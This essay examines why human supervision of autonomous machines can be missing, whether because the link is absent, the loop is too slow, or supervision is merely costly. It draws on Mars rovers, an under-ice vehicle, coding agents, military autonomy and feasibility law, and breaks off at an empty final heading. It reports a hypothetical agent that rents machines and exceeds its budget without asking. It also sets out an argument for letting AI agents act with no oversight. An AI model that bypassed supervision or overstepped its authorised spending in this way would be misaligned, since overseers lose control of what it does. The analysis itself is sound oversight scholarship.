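# Impossible, Too Slow or Merely Costly: When Human Supervision of Autonomous Systems Cannot Be Had

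## Supervision of a machine and three reasons it may be missing

Human supervision of an autonomous machine is a person's ability to check what the machine does and to change or stop it, before, during or after the action. The subject has grown as more machines have become able to work alone for hours or weeks. These include underwater vehicles, spacecraft, some weapons and, more recently, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer. Often nobody supervises such a machine while it works, for reasons that vary widely from case to case.

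In January 2024 a seven-metre underwater vehicle named Ran disappeared under Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica. Unlike a remotely operated vehicle, Ran had no cable through which a pilot could steer it (National Oceanography Centre, *What Are Autonomous Underwater Vehicles?*). The scientists programmed its route in advance and had no continuous contact with it under ice 200 to 500 metres thick (University of Gothenburg, *Underwater vehicle gone missing under a glacier*). Its acoustic link to the ship reached two to three kilometres, but a single dive could cover 300 kilometres (University of Gothenburg, *Ran*). Ran never reached the rendezvous point, and a search with acoustic equipment, helicopters and drones found nothing.

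On 18 February 2021, the rover Perseverance landed on Mars. The descent through the atmosphere took about seven minutes, and a radio signal from Mars took more than eleven to reach Earth. By the time the mission team heard that the spacecraft had entered the atmosphere, the rover was already on the ground, according to NASA's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent, and Landing Profile*.

In the last case, Cursor, which makes a code editor, set hundreds of AI agents to build a web browser from scratch and let them run for close to a week. They wrote over a million lines of code, or roughly a hundred lines a minute. One of the company's engineers told Fortune (2026) that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". Monks, part of the advertising group S4 Capital, deliberately lets coding agents work unwatched for 36 to 48 hours, according to Digiday's *At S4 Capital's Monks, agents can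 run autonomously, unsupervised for days*. No physical barrier separates these agents from the staff, so people could check every step if someone paid enough of them and accepted the delay.

### Four forms of supervision

In live supervision, which happens while the machine works, a person either approves each action before the machine takes it or watches with a veto, so that the machine carries on unless somebody stops it. A person can also approve a plan in advance, meaning a route, a list of commands or a set of limits that the machine may not cross. Afterwards, a person can review the record, repair what is still repairable and change the instructions for the next run.

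Putting a name on the approval form achieves none of this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, sets four conditions for a review to have any effect. The reviewer must have good enough evidence to judge by, enough time to study it, the power to step in and some way to alter what happens next. Where one of these is missing, the approval is mostly a formality. Someone approving a plan has to judge it on evidence about a place the machine has not yet been, and the underside of a glacier, for example, is often completely unknown. Someone reviewing afterwards may have excellent evidence but no way to change the outcome. Hanjing Shi and Dominic DiFranzo make this point about AI agents in *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), where they write that a checkpoint that comes after the payment or the sent message "records consent too late".

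Much of the writing on AI uses other names for kinds of supervision. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses "human-in-the-loop", "human-on-the-loop" and "human-in-command". In common usage, the person in the loop approves each action, and the person on the loop watches with a veto. The person in command decides whether the system runs at all and on what terms, which comes nearest to approving a plan. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks agents by the role they leave to the user. The first role is the operator, who directs everything, followed by the collaborator and the consultant. Next is the approver, whom the agent consults only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential. Last is the observer, who can read the logs and whose only control is an emergency off-switch. This gives the observer a crude veto while they are watching, but only a review afterwards if they are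 away, whatever the product's label. The paper's main claim is that autonomy is a design decision, so developers can build the same capable agent to ask before every action or never to ask.

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, divide the field differently, into control and oversight, and call both "supervision". Control is operational. It happens before or during the action, aims to prevent failures, and depends on either a person's judgment in real time or limits set beforehand. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and management, and mostly serves to detect and repair failures and give people reasons to avoid future ones.

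Approving each action and approving a plan are therefore control, and reviewing afterwards is oversight. Watching with a veto involves both. Manheim and Homewood class the watching as "active oversight" and the intervention it triggers as control. This is a little awkward, but it separates two things that can fail independently. An operator may see the trouble but have no way to stop it, or have a stop button but fail to notice the trouble.

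Their distinction between oversight and control matters here for two reasons. First, oversight by itself prevents nothing. Preventative oversight always needs some control to act through, and remedial oversight helps only where someone can undo the error, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment. Second, control does not require anyone to be present. The electronics that govern a car's fuel injection run far too fast for a person to follow, so engineers control them with limits fixed in advance. A machine that nobody can reach may be under control in the same way. But such limits suffice without a person only if their designers have covered every relevant system and scenario. That is routine for a fuel pump, and Manheim and Homewood think it is impossible where the context shifts or the scope of action has no bounds.

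### Three questions, asked in order

When live supervision is missing, three questions bring out the reason.

The link is absent if no signal can pass between the machine and a person during the period in question. Ran had no link for most of its last dive.

Even when a signal can get through, human supervision may be too slow. The deadline is the time between the first sign of a problem and the moment when nobody can prevent it any more. Supervision is too slow when the report, the human decision and the command together take longer than that. When Perseverance landed on Mars, a signal took 11 minutes and 22 seconds to travel one way, according to NASA's timetable. The round trip alone would therefore have taken nearly 23 minutes, while the whole descent lasted seven.

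Supervision is costly when a person can answer in time, but supervising requires expensive staff or equipment or slows the work considerably. The number of staff needed depends largely on how many machines one person can supervise at once (the fan-out). As an example of lost speed, Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own workforce, waiting for a human reply took up 80% of the time in agent sessions. The browser project also belongs in this category.

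The order of the three reasons matters because a person's response time is relevant only if the message arrives, and the cost of responding is relevant only if the response can come in time to prevent a crash. Measurement can show whether the link is missing or the response too slow, but someone has to decide whether the cost is worth paying.

One reason for missing supervision does not fit neatly under any of the three questions. Manheim and Homewood hold that live review of a language model's code changes is not meaningful in complex systems, because very often even the developers do not understand what a change will do. A reviewer may have a link, plenty of time and a generous budget, and still be unable to judge the change. Part of this difficulty is a matter of cost, since more testing and more reviewers improve understanding. The three questions do not cover the rest. The difficulty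 gives no special support to the argument from remote places, however, because it arises just as much at a desk and with code that people wrote.

The answers also depend on which form of supervision one asks about.

| Form of supervision | Ran under the ice | Perseverance during descent | Software agents overnight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | No: absent link | No: too-slow loop | Yes, at a price |
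| Watching with a veto | No: absent link | No: too-slow loop | Yes, at a price |
| Approving a plan in advance | Yes: programmed route | Yes: guidance settled before entry | Yes: written requirements |
| Reviewing afterwards | Only if the vehicle returns | Yes | Yes, at a price |

People can approve a machine's plan even when it is too far away for them to veto its actions. Keith Comeaux, deputy chief engineer of the Mars 2020 mission, told Tech Briefs that navigators follow the spacecraft's position closely for about five days before entry. In the last day or two they can make a small correction to its course and load their latest estimate of its position into the guidance program. They cannot "joystick" the landing because of the signal delay. Nobody could supervise the spacecraft during the seven minutes of the landing, but people had settled what it would do in that time over years of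 preparation.

When people can approve a vehicle's plan but cannot supervise it live, its makers improve the systems it carries. Nobody can communicate with the vehicle under the glacier, so Ran's successor will have better navigation, decision-support and safety systems.

### The safe waiting state

Many deadlines exist only because a machine keeps going. If it can stop and wait for instructions without causing or suffering harm, it has a safe waiting state, and a late answer only delays its work.

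A rover on Mars illustrates this. According to NASA, commands take between 3 and 22 minutes to reach it, depending on where the two planets are in their orbits. A question and its answer therefore take 6 to 44 minutes, plus the time to think. If the rover had to keep rolling towards a doubtful patch of sand, no one on Earth could help it in time. But the rover can stop, and the sand is unlikely to change overnight while the team studies the pictures. Supervision that would have been too slow is then merely costly, because the rover loses a day of driving.

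Waiting is safe only if stopping does no harm and an instruction eventually comes. In an example from Manheim and Homewood, a self-driving car's failsafe is to pull over and await instructions, which works only if somebody notices. If the operator later uses the car for deliveries, with no one inside, it may pull over and be left waiting.

A vehicle under an ice shelf can't receive messages, and it can't wait indefinitely because its batteries run down (36 hours was the limit for Ran). Steve McPhail, who led the team for Autosub, a British vehicle that surveyed under Antarctic ice, told SatNews (2009) that every system had to work perfectly there or the vehicle would be lost, with "no hope of rescue 60 km in". A capsule that meets the Martian atmosphere at 20,000 kilometres an hour cannot stop at all. Most software agents, by contrast, can pause between two steps and lose only time. But an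 agent halfway through moving a customer database from one system to another may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

### One mission, three situations

A single machine can pass through all three situations, as the Perseverance rover has. In the days before entry, the link worked and there was time to use it, so supervision was merely costly, and NASA provided the navigators and antennas it required. During the seven minutes of descent, the communication loop was too slow. Since then, the rover has received its instructions daily, in reserved time on an antenna of the Deep Space Network, NASA's system of large dishes for communicating with spacecraft. The team could approve every movement separately, but the rover would stand still between answers, using up a large part of the mission's life. Supervision is therefore costly, and the team sensibly economises on it by approving a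 day's plan at a time.

About every two years the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and communication stops. In the latest such period, according to Mars Daily's *NASA team presses MAVEN recovery before Mars solar conjunction*, NASA was to suspend all commands and communications from 29 December 2025 to 16 January 2026. NASA (2026) describes contact with Mars missions during these weeks as not possible. NASA had earlier explained more exactly that hot gas from the Sun could corrupt a command on its way and make a spacecraft behave unexpectedly, so engineers stop sending any. A link may therefore be treated as missing because it is unreliable. Plan approval continues, since engineers send a list of simple commands for the coming weeks before the gap. NASA announced that during the November 2023 gap the rovers and orbiters would go on collecting limited data.

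People could not supervise Perseverance live during the seven minutes of its landing in 2021, and they cannot for a few weeks every two years. For the rest of the mission, the obstacle is expense.

### What the three situations are supposed to justify

People who defend machines that act without human supervision often cite deep space, the sea floor, jammed battlefields and missile defence. These examples may well justify some autonomy, but how much, and for which machines, depends on whether the communication link is absent, the loop between human and machine is too slow, or supervision is costly. These reasons are easy to confuse. Manheim and Homewood group the last two together in passing when they write that limits set in advance can be the only viable strategy because of "speed of the system or the economics of requiring human involvement". This doesn't affect their argument, since the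 remedy is the same in both cases. But speed and economics are very different reasons for leaving a machine unsupervised. No budget will make a radio signal from Mars arrive sooner, whereas a company can hire reviewers, run fewer agents or let them wait until morning.

Most of the cases people cite may be ones where supervision is merely costly. If so, the exotic examples lend little support to using fully autonomous agents in ordinary settings, meaning AI systems that choose and carry out their own actions without human approval or live supervision. This conclusion would be wrong if ordinary work turned out to be full of deadlines shorter than human reaction time, in places where the machine has no safe way to wait.

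## The view that some settings force machines to act alone

The case for letting machines act alone starts with settings where no signal can reach a person, or where the answer cannot come back in time, so only the machine can decide. The clearest examples come from spaceflight.

### The speed of light

In October 2018 NASA brought together more than 90 people from industry, universities and the agency itself to discuss autonomy in future science missions. It set up eight teams, one for each destination or field of science, and asked them for bold missions that autonomous technology would make possible. Their reports do not commit the agency to anything. Every team found autonomy essential, but a mission that people could comfortably run from the ground would not have met the request, so the teams' reasons are more informative than their agreement.

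The team that studied the Sun and its surroundings proposed a probe that would leave the Sun's sphere of influence and travel for 50 years, to a thousand times the distance between the Earth and the Sun. At that distance, a signal takes nearly six days each way. The team wrote that autonomous operation is "the only way to execute these missions given the distance involved". The probe would have to find and repair its own faults. Because it could send very little data home, it would also have to notice when it had entered an interesting region and record faster there.

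The case is stronger where the machine cannot safely stop and wait. One team imagined a "cryobot", a probe that would bore through the ice of Europa or Enceladus, moons of Jupiter and Saturn, to the ocean beneath. Messages would take hours, the cryobot could not stop on the way down, and for about two weeks around each solar conjunction no message would get through. The harsh radiation at Europa and the shifting plumes of Enceladus, in the team's words, "prohibit human-in-the-loop control". The Venus team's lander could not wait for advice either, because it would not last long on a surface at about 460°C, under some 90 times the air pressure on Earth.

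Other teams used equally firm language for milder difficulties. The Mars team wanted a fleet of rovers and helicopters, with a lander and an orbiter, to map underground water across a zone 100 kilometres in radius. The team wrote that these machines "cannot wait" for daily instructions from Earth. The Perseverance rover does wait for daily instructions, so the obstacle is the pace of the work and the number of machines. The astrophysics team, which wanted robots to assemble a 20-metre telescope in space, gave both signal delay and mission cost as reasons for autonomy. It also wanted the robots to put themselves into a safe state when something went wrong, so that engineers on the ground could step in.

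The argument becomes more urgent when a spacecraft is under attack. The Space Review's *Space autonomy needs an authority architecture before 2027* describes a hypothetical American early-warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, the high orbit in which a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation. Another spacecraft closes in, and the satellite has seconds to dodge or use its defences. An operator on the ground has to see the threat on a screen, work out the geometry, get approval from superiors and transmit a command, by which time it is too late. The article attributes the delay mainly to the signal's travel time, but the argument holds as long as the four steps together take longer than the threat allows, and people carry out three of them.

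Jamming can break this too-slow loop entirely. According to The Space Review, satellites now face jamming, dazzled sensors and cyberattacks daily or nearly so. The article argues that when an attack cuts the link, human approval is "physically impossible" and the satellite can survive and finish its mission only by acting autonomously.

Even so, the essay makes a fairly narrow claim. On land, at sea and in the air, its writer regards a human decision on weapons as both the preferred doctrine and technically feasible. For space, the writer proposes an "authority architecture", in which military doctrine and the satellite's software would fix which decisions the satellite may take, past which thresholds and on whose responsibility. The satellite would also keep a tamper-proof record for commanders to audit once contact returned. People would no longer supervise it live, but would put more effort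 into approving plans beforehand and reviewing actions afterwards.

### Six conditions in which autonomy pays

The Defense Science Board (2016), a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, studied where autonomy would help the armed forces and urged them to adopt it faster. The board named six conditions in which more autonomy is valuable, but only two of them can make live supervision impossible.

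| Condition | The Board's examples | Obstacle to live supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions must be quick | Cyber operations, missile defence | Too-slow loop |
| Data are plentiful and varied | Imagery, intelligence analysis | Costly supervision |
| Communication is intermittent | Contested communications, undersea operations | Absent link |
| Action is complex | Air operations centre, missions with several purposes | Costly supervision |
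| The mission is dangerous | Contested operations, clean-up after a chemical or nuclear attack | None in itself |
| The mission is long | Persistent surveillance | Costly supervision |

The data condition does not necessarily prevent human supervision. The Defense Science Board found that airborne sensors were collecting far more data than the radio links could carry, and it wanted the aircraft to process the data on board. But a link too narrow for all the raw video may still carry a summary to the ground and an order back. Analysts on the ground were reviewing surveillance footage by hand, although little of it mattered. That is slow and expensive, but more analysts would make it faster.

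Complexity raises the same issue. Planning an air operation often took several days, as staff worked through objectives, targets, intelligence and the coordination of forces one stage at a time. Software can make this much faster, but nothing in the description suggests that staff could not check its plan. Similarly, when a mission outlasts one operator's shift, a second operator can take over.

Danger is a reason to take people out of a vehicle, but they can still steer it from somewhere safe. The armed forces had already done this on a large scale. By the Board's count, they had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40% of all their aircraft, and people operated the vast majority of their robots and unmanned vehicles remotely. Danger rules out supervision only when combined with another obstacle, typically an enemy who jams the link.

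The Board itself made a claim about value, writing of each condition that more autonomy "is valuable" or "can" achieve something. It expected most autonomous combat systems to act under a field commander's direct oversight. It came closest to claiming impossibility when it compared armies with businesses. A company can give the easy parts of a job to a machine and leave the hard parts to people for as long as that is cheaper, but the Board warned that in contested environments, using people to make up for a machine's limits may prove "challenging (or impossible)".

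The Defense Science Board's other main argument was that American forces should decide faster than an adversary could, and it expected some adversaries to place fewer restrictions on lethal autonomous weapons than the United States does. By this argument, a side that requires human approval can lose to one that does not, even when the communications link works and a person could in principle have answered.

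### The missile and the sleeping soldiers

Missile defence, the Board's example of a decision that must be made too quickly for people, was at the centre of a public dispute ten years later between Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Anthropic's terms forbade the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans.

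Accounts of the conversation conflict. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, placed it in early December 2025. Michael asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether the company would refuse to help because of its rule on autonomous weapons if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's models could stop them. People familiar with the administration said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. Sources familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defence from the rule. An Anthropic spokesman called the story about asking permission "patently false" and said every version of the company's proposed contract language would have allowed missile defence.

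The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* places the meeting in January and identifies the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile. A defence official paraphrased Amodei's answer as an offer to take a call and work something out. Anthropic again denied that account, and no transcript has settled which account is correct.

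Michael gave his own account of the dispute on the *All-In* podcast in March 2026, after the Pentagon had formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and so cut it off from defence work. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he connected the dispute to Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, which would put American weapons in space. In his scenario, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator might not be able to tell by eye what to aim at. He said an autonomous response would carry little risk because it happens in space and "you're just trying to hit something that's trying to get you".

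His other example was a laser that autonomously shoots down drones approaching a military base while soldiers sleep. He asked who could oppose that. He gave no reaction time for the laser. The example is appealing because the laser protects people who cannot defend themselves, and the risk is low because it destroys machines.

Two months later Michael explained the 90 seconds differently. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* reports that, at a Senate hearing on 19 May, he described a space-based interceptor that would hit the missile within 90 seconds of launch, before it separates into decoys and several munitions. In this account, the 90 seconds is how long the missile remains a single target, not how long a person needs to approve a shot.

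The two sides were closer on missile defence than the quarrel suggests. According to Michael in SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to his missile example by offering an exception, and offered another for drone swarms. This fits the company's claim that it was willing to exempt missile defence, though it does not show what Amodei said about a phone call. Michael objected to the use of exceptions. "Exceptions doesn't work," he said, because he could not predict everything the military might use AI for over the next 20 years. The Pentagon therefore wanted permission for "all lawful use".

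Anthropic refused, saying that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That objection is about how the machine would perform, so a shorter deadline does not answer it. The Pentagon did not ask for machines to make every decision. Its spokesman said that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, and a senior official told reporters that a human would remain in the loop on any decision to use nuclear weapons, as The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. The break has lasted, and by September 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 90% of the Pentagon's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic.

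### Software that nobody can follow

Some researchers now make a similar claim about software, where distance does not matter. Computers have long made some decisions too quickly for anyone to approve them. The Defense Science Board gave the example of automated tools that checked more than 1,200 American payment card transactions a second and identified the fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds. Cardholders would not wait at the till for a person to approve each payment.

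Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, extend the point to autonomous systems in general. They trace human control from the steam engine, whose operator controlled it directly with valves, to systems that learn from data. These systems, they write, act faster than people react and often make decisions people cannot understand, "making direct supervision impossible". Liu and Xu combine two obstacles here, speed and opacity, but slowing the machine would remove only the first.

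Ian Foster, a computer scientist at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, argues mainly from the number of agents. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026), he writes that supervising a single agent in detail may be feasible, but "with hundreds, it is not." The agents he describes run all the time and pursue goals that may take hours or days, so nobody can direct them command by command. By the time someone notices a problem, the agent may have long since made the decisions that caused it, perhaps with no one watching.

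In his example, an agent that looks after a company's rented computers detects a fault and, without asking, rents more machines, runs paid diagnostic tools and reverses recent changes. The company learns what this cost only after the agent has overspent its budget. Several such programs can do more damage when they interact. Foster recalls that in the Flash Crash of 2010, automated traders amplified a market collapse by reacting to one another.

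The strongest version of the claim combines speed and scale to argue that a company cannot have both live supervision and the benefit of the agents. If the agents slowed down enough for a person to follow them, they would lose the advantage that made them worth using. Watching all of them would take something like the staff whose work they were meant to do.

The two papers use the claim to argue for better control. Liu and Xu would let AI decide alone on routine, low-risk tasks, require human supervision for moderate risks, and leave the final decision to people where the risk is high, as with surgical robots and autonomous weapons. Foster wants rules for when an agent must stop and ask, and simple safeguards outside the agent that block forbidden actions whatever it decides. He also mentions spacecraft, whose signal delays rule out human control, as forerunners of today's agents. He notes,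 however, that engineers write the branches of a spacecraft's mission plan beforehand, whereas an agent can devise its plan as it goes.

### From remote places to ordinary work

None of these people makes the full argument from the remote settings to fully autonomous agents in general use. Its premises come from several of them, and some would reject its conclusion. The steps below are in the order that makes the argument most persuasive.

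1. In some settings nobody can supervise a machine while it acts, because no signal gets through or because harm would come before a person could answer. A probe boring through Europa's ice, a jammed satellite and an interceptor with 90 seconds to act are examples.
2. Some of the work in those settings is too valuable to give up, and a machine that waited for a person would fail at it.
3. People should therefore build machines that act in those settings without live supervision. (The Space Review's case ends here, and it covers only space.)
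4. Software agents act so fast, and in such numbers, that nobody can supervise them live either.
5. If the impossibility of supervision justifies unsupervised machines in space or in missile defence, it justifies unsupervised software agents too.
6. Nobody can list in advance all the tasks for which people will need such agents, so permission for them to act alone should be general. (This is Michael's objection to exceptions, applied beyond the military.)
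7. Developers should therefore build fully autonomous agents, and people should use them for ordinary work without approving or watching what they do.

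## The view that supervision is usually available at a price

Steps 1 and 4 of that argument both depend on the word "can", as in the claims that nobody can supervise the probe under Europa's ice and that nobody can supervise several hundred software agents. Opponents accept the first claim but dispute the second, along with many of the cases in between. They think supervision is possible in most of the places described as beyond it, but nobody has paid for a link, a nearer operator, more staff or a slower machine.

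A cable, a relay or a larger antenna can supply a missing communication link. Moving the operator closer to the machine shortens the round trip. With more staff, each person has fewer machines to watch. A machine that works more slowly, or that has a safe waiting state, gives the supervisor more time before the deadline.

All of these take extra money or slow the work, sometimes greatly, and the thesis does not settle whether anyone should accept that. It is about most cases, so it would be refuted by a long list of ordinary jobs in which no purchase would have made supervision available, but not by a single exception such as a landing on Mars.

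### What an impossibility excuses

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, defends a version in which people are obligated to do only what they have both the ability and the opportunity to do at the time. He argues that obligations correspond to reasons for action, and that reasons for action correspond to actions the person could take. During the Perseverance landing, NASA's engineers had the ability to command a spacecraft, but for seven minutes they had no opportunity to do it.

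Another argument for the principle, which Bradley (2024) discusses, starts from the intuition that inability is an excuse. This is why it matters in practice whether supervision is called impossible or costly. The Gothenburg scientists can fully explain why nobody steered Ran away from trouble by saying that no signal could reach it. Asking Cursor why nobody supervised its browser agents raises further questions about how many reviewers the job would have needed, what they would have caught, and who decided to do without them. Nobody is responsible for a physical limit such as the speed of light, but someone has to weigh a cost and can be held to account for weighing it badly.

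This excuse, however, covers only the failure to supervise the machine, not the decision to send it. The scientists could have kept Ran on deck. If the duty is "supervise this machine if you run it", an operator who cannot supervise can still comply by not running it. So the case for autonomy depends more on its second step, that the work is too valuable to give up, than on the impossibility of supervision. Few people would call off a glacier survey whose worst likely outcome is a lost vehicle. But if a machine might kill strangers, the same impossibility could be a reason not to run it.

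### Feasible, but perhaps not worth it

Political philosophers have dealt with a similar confusion, because critics often dismiss a reform as infeasible when they mean that it is expensive or unpopular. Much of the recent literature starts from *Political Feasibility*, by Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, which proposes two tests. The first is a yes-or-no test, under which an agent (a person or an organised group) can feasibly bring about an outcome only if no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, prevents it. The second is a matter of degree, and an outcome is more feasible the more likely it is to come about, given soft constraints, if the agent tries. Soft constraints are economic, institutional and cultural circumstances that make success less likely but that people can overcome.

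Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, writes the tests as probabilities. An outcome O is feasible in the yes-or-no sense if some agent has an available action A for which P(O | A) > 0. Its degree of feasibility is P(O | A*), where A* is the available action that makes O most likely. Let O be the outcome that a person sees what a machine is about to do in time to stop it. During the descent of Perseverance, no available action gave O a probability above zero. For the coding agents that Monks leaves unwatched, O becomes nearly certain once the company hires reviewers and makes the agents wait for them.

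Neither formula includes a price. In Lawford-Smith's example, somebody must pick a vineyard's grapes before they rot, but the nearest group able to do it is several countries away. Flying the pickers in would take a lot of time and money. She says the harvest is still strictly feasible, though it may not be worth the expense. Likewise, staffing a night shift to read an agent's log is feasible, even if it may not be worth it.

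Lawford-Smith also assumes that the agent chooses to act. She does not want to let people "off the moral hook", so their unwillingness to do something is no reason to stop demanding it. A company's reluctance to hire reviewers therefore doesn't make review any less feasible, though other people's reluctance does count, as part of the circumstances in which the company acts. The Defense Science Board's worry about an enemy who decides faster may be a good reason not to insist on human approval, but it doesn't affect feasibility on her account, which leaves out desirability and risk.

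Feasibility also depends on who is acting. Silva (2019), in *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, compares volunteers who campaign for American health reform in their spare time with a senator, who need only vote for the bill. Similarly, a customer whose agent has no pause function may have no way to approve its actions, while the developer could add a pause function. The claim "I can't supervise it" may therefore be true of the customer but not of the developer.

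### When courts treat a cost as an impossibility

Lawyers have distinguished less strictly between high cost and impossibility. In 1911 contractors building a concrete bridge across the Arroyo Seco, a ravine in South Pasadena, agreed to take all the earth and gravel they needed from one company's land, mostly at five cents a cubic yard. They took 50,131 cubic yards from it and got another 50,869 elsewhere, and the landowner sued. The land held far more than the job needed, but the rest lay below the water level. To use it, the contractors would have had to dig it out with a steam dredger and dry it, at ten or twelve times the usual cost per yard.

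In *Mineral Park Land Co. v. Howard* (1916), the trial court awarded the landowner $2,043.45 for gravel left in the ground, apparently on the principle that difficulty does not excuse anyone from an unqualified promise. The California Supreme Court struck out the award. It reasoned that a thing is impossible in law when it is not practicable, and not practicable when it can be done only at "an excessive and unreasonable cost". It added that unexpected expense or a loss on the deal would not have been enough.

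The California Supreme Court kept the rule in later cases. In *Lloyd v. Murphy* it cited *Mineral Park* for the view that impossibility now includes "extreme impracticability". In *City of Vernon v. City of Los Angeles* it upheld the end of contracts between the two cities because performance had become impossible except at an unreasonable expense that the contracts had not contemplated.

An operator who says that supervision is impossible might cite this ruling, because the judges treated a cost of ten times the normal price as a form of impossibility. But they excused the contractors because both sides had wrongly assumed, when they signed, that the land held enough usable gravel. A company that starts several hundred agents, by contrast, knows beforehand that it doesn't have enough people to watch them.

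The consequences in *Mineral Park* were also different. The landowner lost a sale but kept the gravel, and nobody outside the contract was worse off. The contractors got gravel elsewhere and used just as much in the bridge. An operator who gives up supervision as impracticable, runs the machine anyway and adds no other protection is asking for more than the judges granted.

### The objection that anything is possible at some price

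A large enough cost may count as an impossibility, but with an unlimited budget, nearly every impossibility also becomes a cost. For example, a crew orbiting Mars in February 2021 could have sent signals to Perseverance almost instantly. A critic can therefore say that the thesis is trivially true, because supervision is always available at some price. On this view, no case belongs in the categories of the absent link or the too-slow loop, and calling a case "merely costly" is uninformative.

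Lawford-Smith (2011) found the same difficulty in the idea of feasibility. If feasibility means no more than conceptual or metaphysical possibility, she wrote, almost every proposal by political philosophers will count as feasible, including those of anarchists, communists and utopians. Her general remedy is to measure feasibility by degrees, which helps only a little here because the degree measures the chance of success and not the expense. The time limit in her definition helps more. The agent must have the action available within the relevant period, and nobody could have put a crew in orbit around Mars by the day of the landing.

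Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, distinguishes absolute feasibility, which depends on the world's physical resources and the true laws of science, from relative feasibility, which depends on the resources and techniques known at the time. In the early twentieth century, space flight was feasible in the absolute sense but not in the relative sense. A radio signal faster than light is infeasible in both.

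Lawford-Smith counts the absolute limit of a budget or a workforce as a hard constraint on a construction project, at least for the time being, once every way of getting more has been exhausted. The philosopher David Wiens goes further, as Silva reports. He argues that it is a mistake to treat economic constraints as soft, because all resources are finite and spending them on one goal rules out others. Silva replies that some financial limits are hard and others are not, and that the relevant resources are those available to the agent in question, not those of the whole world. That seems right for supervision, since we can't tell from the world's supply of engineers whether Cursor could have hired more of them.

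Together, these ideas suggest a workable test. Supervision was impossible for a project if no technology known at the time could have supplied it by when it was needed and on a scale comparable to the project's own. If some known technology could have done so, supervision was available at a price.

Perseverance is a fair test because one mission contains both cases. A crew at Mars falls short on every count, since nobody has sent people there, nobody could have done so by 2021, and the expedition would have been far larger than the rover mission it was meant to assist. The loop during the descent was therefore too slow in a way that money could not fix. On the surface, where the rover can wait for an answer, NASA's existing technology is enough, and supervision is merely costly. These classifications can change, since a crew in Martian orbit decades from now might make supervision of some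 later landing merely costly too.

It has an obvious weakness because operators choose the scale of their own projects. A company that assigns three engineers to several hundred agents could claim that live supervision is out of proportion to the project. Hamlin's idea of co-feasibility, that several actions may each be feasible alone but not all together, describes the situation well, since one engineer could follow any one of the agents but not all of them. But the company chose the number of agents, whereas defenders of a base attacked by a hundred drones did not choose the number they face, and their deadline is real.

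So the limits in the test have to come from the task and its surroundings, not from the operator's preferences. This follows Lawford-Smith's rule that an agent's unwillingness does not reduce what is feasible for that agent. Her remarks on time support the same conclusion. She cannot speak Portuguese now, but she can enrol in a class and so could speak it later. An operator who had years to build a link, declined, and now truthfully reports that there isn't one should have to answer for the decision at the design stage.

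No exact threshold determines when the cost of supervision is too far above the project's own cost. In *Mineral Park*, ten or twelve times the usual price was enough. A threshold of about that size would be easy to defend, but an extra 50% would not.

### Those who would refuse the saving

People who agree that supervision is usually a matter of cost can still disagree about whether anyone has to provide it. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues, all at the AI company Hugging Face, argue firmly for supervision on the grounds that the more control a user hands over, the greater the risk to people.

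They arrange agents on a scale of five levels. The lowest is a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next. The next three, in ascending order, are models that choose between paths in a program, models that choose which tool to use and how, and models that decide whether to take another step. The highest is a model that writes and runs new code, which they call a fully autonomous agent.

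The researchers gathered claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency. They then considered how rising autonomy affects each value. They thought efficiency and helpfulness could improve or suffer, but saw growing risks to safety, security and privacy. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code the agent can use, so they can, for instance, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open security breaches that developers did not foresee. An agent given access to a bank account to shop for its owner could also empty the account.

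They find "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms, and they recommend semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. The analysis rests on reasoned judgment and contains no accident rates for agents at different levels of autonomy, so it gives grounds for expecting risk to rise with autonomy but does not measure how steeply. "No clear benefit" also overstates their case, since they find that accurate systems could make people more efficient as autonomy increases. This criticism does not affect the more modest claim that people can have much of the benefit while keeping some control.

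Their definition also does not depend on supervision. An agent that writes and runs new code is at the top of their scale even if a person approves every run, while an agent restricted to a fixed set of tools is one level lower even if it works all weekend unsupervised. The danger they describe is greatest when an agent writes and runs new code with nobody watching.

They end with a case from the kind of setting that defenders of autonomy like to cite. In 1980, they recount, computers falsely reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way to North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations and command posts prepared for war. People had very little time, but they used it to compare different warning systems and recognised the false alarm. The case shows that a short deadline can leave enough time for a check, and that a check is worth most when the mistake would be irreversible.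 It doesn't rebut Emil Michael's example of an interceptor with 90 seconds to act, where a mistaken shot wastes a missile.

### Those who think a cost can be reason enough

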